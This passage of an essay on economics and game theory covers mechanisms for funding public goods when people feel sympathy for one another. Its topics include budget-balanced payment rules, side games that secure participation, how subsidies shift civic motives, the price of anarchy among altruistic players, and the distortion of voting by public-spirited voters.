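Such a rule can work with a balanced budget for every possible distribution of values and weights if and only if it maximises the sum of personal payoffs. The payments must follow the expected externality formula, apart from adjustments whose average neither person can influence.

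Rules that respond to sympathy fail because they let people gain by misstating their sympathy as well as their values. With two people and a balanced budget, one receives whatever the other pays, so a single payment has to deter both kinds of lie. Daske shows that no payment can deter both for a rule of this type unless the decision ignores sympathy.

The difficulty disappears, and almost any decision rule becomes possible, if there is outside money or a willingness to destroy some money. The same is true with a balanced budget if everyone knows the sympathy weights. A welfare measure that gives extra weight to well-liked people therefore has a practical disadvantage that the personal measure does not. This adds to the moral arguments for the personal measure, though it matters less for a foundation that already supplies outside money.

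The 2026 version of *The Incentive Costs of Welfare Judgments* loosens the result. A rule that needs no outside money may now maximise total personal surplus plus a "relational component", provided the component has a particular form. Daske's examples for public goods include protection for minorities and subsidiarity, the principle of leaving decisions to the smallest group that can make them.

### Getting everyone to take part

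Honest reports are of little use if people refuse to join. If Ivy is selfish and values the path at −2, she expects to lose 1 from it, because it is built half the time, and to receive 0.5 from Jack. She therefore expects to end up 0.5 worse off than if she had stayed out.

Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, solve this problem with a side game that exploits people's private knowledge of their own sympathies. In their example, each of two players is equally likely to be selfish or to put a weight of 0.5 on the other's money. They report which they are:

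- If both say they are selfish, each pays $1.
- If both say they are altruistic, each receives $1.
- If they differ, the altruist pays the selfish player $2.

When the other player is honest, the average results are:

| Player | Report | Own money | Other player's money | Prosocial utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | +0.50 | −1.50 | +0.50 |
| Selfish | Altruistic | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
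| Altruistic | Altruistic | −0.50 | +1.50 | +0.25 |
| Altruistic | Selfish | +0.50 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

Both types prefer to be honest, and both expect to be better off. The selfish player gains money and ignores the other's loss, while the altruist loses money but values the other's gain more. If Ivy and Jack played this game for double the stakes, a selfish Ivy with a value of −2 would expect to win 1, which is more than her loss of 0.5 on the path, so she would join.

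The payments balance only on average, so a third person has to collect $2 when both players are selfish and pay out $2 when both are altruistic. They would do this for a small fee. If each player pays 10 cents, the altruist's utility falls by 15 cents, because they also count half of the other player's fee. The altruist still gains 10 cents.

The game creates no wealth. By the personal measure, its only value is in getting people to accept a mechanism that leads to good decisions. Daske and March call it a money pump because an outsider could use the same game to extract fees from the players without taking any risk.

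Their main theorem is that any group of three or more can solve any problem of this kind with a mechanism in which everyone reports honestly and agrees to take part, the budget balances exactly, and the decision maximises the sum of personal payoffs. The mechanism applies the expected externality formula to every pair of members and adds a side game. In principle, 25 people with private valuations and sympathies could choose the best funding level for a good and pay for it themselves, without a matching fund.

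Two people cannot do this with a side game, because with a balanced budget one person's winnings are the other's losses. If each values their own money more than the other's, each benefits only by winning money on average, and they cannot both do that.

The theorem guarantees the best decision by the personal measure. Daske and March require every sympathy weight to be below 1/(2n − 3) to guarantee Pareto efficiency by prosocial utilities as well. For 25 people the limit is 1/47, so a budget of 0.5 spread evenly just qualifies, but a budget of 1 does not. Above the limit, several people may want to give money to a shared favourite, as Dan and Eve wanted to give to Finn.

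A real group would find the mechanism hard to use. Its members would have to agree on how likely each pattern of values and sympathies was. They would also have to be able to pay very large sums when they lose the side game, because the organiser secures participation by raising the stakes until the expected winnings exceed anyone's expected loss. Both requirements are much more demanding than anything QF requires of donors.

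### When subsidies change how much people care

All these mechanisms take people's sympathies as given, but a subsidy or match that runs for decades may change those sympathies. Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*, model a society where some people, the Civics, always contribute to a public good. Others contribute only if the cost, after any subsidy, is less than the value of being taken for a Civic.

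That value depends on how many contributors really are Civics. A subsidy brings in more of the others, so contributing becomes weaker evidence of good character. Suppose half the people are Civics, the costs of contributing are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a certain reputation as a Civic is worth 1. The model then gives these results:

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 | Subsidy of 0.5, if reputation were unaffected |
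|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation value of contributing | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Highest cost at which non-Civics contribute | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Share of people who contribute | 68% | 78% | 81% |
| Average disadvantage of being a Civic | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The last row determines how values spread, because parents in the model raise their children to have whichever values will leave them better off. The subsidy reduces the disadvantage of being a Civic, which encourages parents to raise Civics. The loss of reputation value partly offsets this effect but can never reverse it. Civics are still at a disadvantage, so upbringing alone cannot sustain them, and Hwang and Bowles add public efforts such as schooling.

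Because this side effect on reputation makes each unit of subsidy less effective, a planner needs a larger subsidy to reach a given level of contributions. In the example, getting 80 per cent of people to contribute takes a subsidy of 0.58. A planner who ignored the effect would choose 0.47 and miss the target. But a planner who weighs benefits against costs, rather than aiming for a fixed target, may prefer to spend less because each unit achieves less.

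Hwang and Bowles identify conditions under which the first consideration matters more. *Social Preferences and Public Economics* finds cases of both kinds, and also that incentives can strengthen social preferences as well as weaken them. Evidence that a subsidy weakens people's civic motives therefore doesn't by itself justify cutting the subsidy. The planner also needs to know whether total contributions still rise, and how much an additional contribution is worth.

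### Why altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse

Computer scientists ask more generally how much efficiency a group can lose at a Nash equilibrium in the worst case. The price of anarchy is the group's cost at the worst equilibrium divided by its lowest possible cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, calculate these ratios for players who minimise (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the group's total cost. When the group's cost is the sum of its members' costs, this is the version of Edgeworth's model that includes other people's costs, with a sympathy weight of α.

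In cost-sharing games, everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its cost. With n players, the total cost at the worst equilibrium can be n/(1 − α) times the lowest possible total, a ratio that rises with the level of altruism, α. Suppose 25 neighbours share an old generator that costs 25 a month, and a new one costing 1 a month would serve them all. Each neighbour pays 1 now and would also pay 1 after switching alone, so selfish neighbours may stay with the old generator even though it costs 25 times as much as the new one.

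If everyone has a sympathy weight of 0.5 and the old generator costs 50, each neighbour pays 2. A neighbour who switched alone would save 1, but the other 24 would have to pay 2 more in total to cover the missing share. At a weight of 0.5, this increase cancels the saving, so nobody switches. The neighbours keep a generator that costs 50 times as much as necessary because each is reluctant to burden the others.

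Altruism has a similar effect in congestion games, where players choose among roads or machines that get slower as more people use them. Someone who moves to a quieter road slows down the people already on it, so altruistic drivers may stay in a bad pattern that selfish drivers would abandon. When delays rise linearly with use, the worst-case ratio of total delay in equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for complete altruists (α = 1).

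The guarantees for the best equilibrium improve at the same time:

| Game | Ratio | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sharing, 25 players | Worst equilibrium | 25 | 50 |
| Cost-sharing, 25 players | Best equilibrium, at most | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Congestion | Worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Congestion | Best equilibrium, at most | 2 | 1.33 |

Sympathy makes donors more reluctant to leave an outcome, whether it is good or bad, so it is most useful when someone can first steer the group to a good equilibrium. Direct giving among the 25 donors has only one equilibrium funding level, so more sympathy cannot trap them at a worse one.

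Altruism can also improve the worst case. When each player uses one machine and all have the same machines to choose from, the worst ratio falls from 1.33 for selfish players to 1 for complete altruists. This improvement disappears if players randomise, because the ratio can then be close to 2 at any level of altruism.

#### Games that altruism does not affect

In valid utility games, players choose resources, and the group benefits less from each additional resource. Each player receives at least what their participation adds to the group's total benefit. The price of anarchy, here the best possible welfare divided by the worst equilibrium welfare, is 2 at every level of altruism.

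*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) explains why a mechanism can work whatever donors' sympathies are. Suppose each player receives exactly what they add, meaning the group's total payoff minus what the total would be without them. The other players together then receive what the total would be without that player. The player can't change this amount, so caring about it doesn't affect their choice. This is the same idea as externality-freeness. The paper then shows that a worst-case bound for such a game also holds for altruistic players who receive more than they add.

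For example, suppose villages A and B would each gain 10 from one mobile clinic and nothing from a second. One clinic can serve either village, and the other can serve only A. A funder pays each clinic's operator the benefit that clinic adds. If the flexible clinic is in A, the restricted one adds nothing, so its operator has no reason to run it. While it is idle, moving the flexible clinic to B would only shift the benefit of 10 from A to B. The total can therefore stay at 10 instead of 20, even if both operators are complete altruists, because raising it requires both to change what they do.

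### Voting with concern for everyone

Concern for others helps more reliably when people vote. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) begins with an example in which 100 voters choose between two options. Fifty voters value option a at 1 and option b at 0. The other 50 value a at 0 and b at 100. The vote is tied, and if a wins the tie-break, total welfare is a hundredth of what it would have been under b.

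Flanigan and colleagues define a voting rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the winner's welfare. Rankings do not show how strongly people feel, so when voters are selfish, any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance has unlimited distortion.

A public-spirited voter ranks options by 1 − γ times their own utility plus γ times the average utility of all voters. In the example, a supporter of option a values a at 1 − γ/2 and b at 50γ, so all 100 people vote for b once γ is above about 0.02. A γ of 0.02 is equivalent to a prosocial budget of only 0.02, which would raise direct giving among the 25 donors from 1 to 1.04. Concern for others has more influence on a vote than on a donation because, as with the nobles' tax, nobody has to pay for the better option alone.

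The general limit follows from adding up the votes. Suppose a share x of voters rank the winner above the best option. Each of them must find the winner at least as good after weighing in the average. Summing over these voters gives

(best welfare)/(winner's welfare) ≤ 1 + (1 − γ)/(γx)

In a two-option majority vote, x is at least 1/2, so the ratio is at most 2/γ − 1. This bound is 19 for γ = 0.1 and 3 for γ = 0.5.

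With more options, the voting rule matters. If every voter has at least some public spirit, distortion under plurality voting, where the option with the most first-place votes wins, grows at most linearly with the number of options. Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are. The Copeland winner either beats or ties the best option, or beats another option that does, so distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)², or 9 for γ = 0.5. This bound rises by only a constant factor if some voters are entirely selfish, even if they are close to half the electorate.

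Flanigan and colleagues suggest that citizens' assemblies and other forms of public deliberation could increase public spirit and give voters a better idea of how each option affects others. The limits in their paper still hold when voters make moderate errors in estimating those effects.

Raising public spirit equally among all voters never increases the worst-case distortion of any rule. Under plurality and Copeland's rule, this is true even if public spirit rises more for some voters than for others. But under any rule that respects unanimous agreement and has no dictator, there are elections in which an increase in some voters' public spirit leads to a worse winner.

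The results also depend on voters caring about everyone equally. Flanigan and colleagues distinguish this public spirit from altruism towards particular people or groups. Voters who care mainly about their friends may rank a well-liked group's project above one that would do more good, much as they would overfund it under QF.
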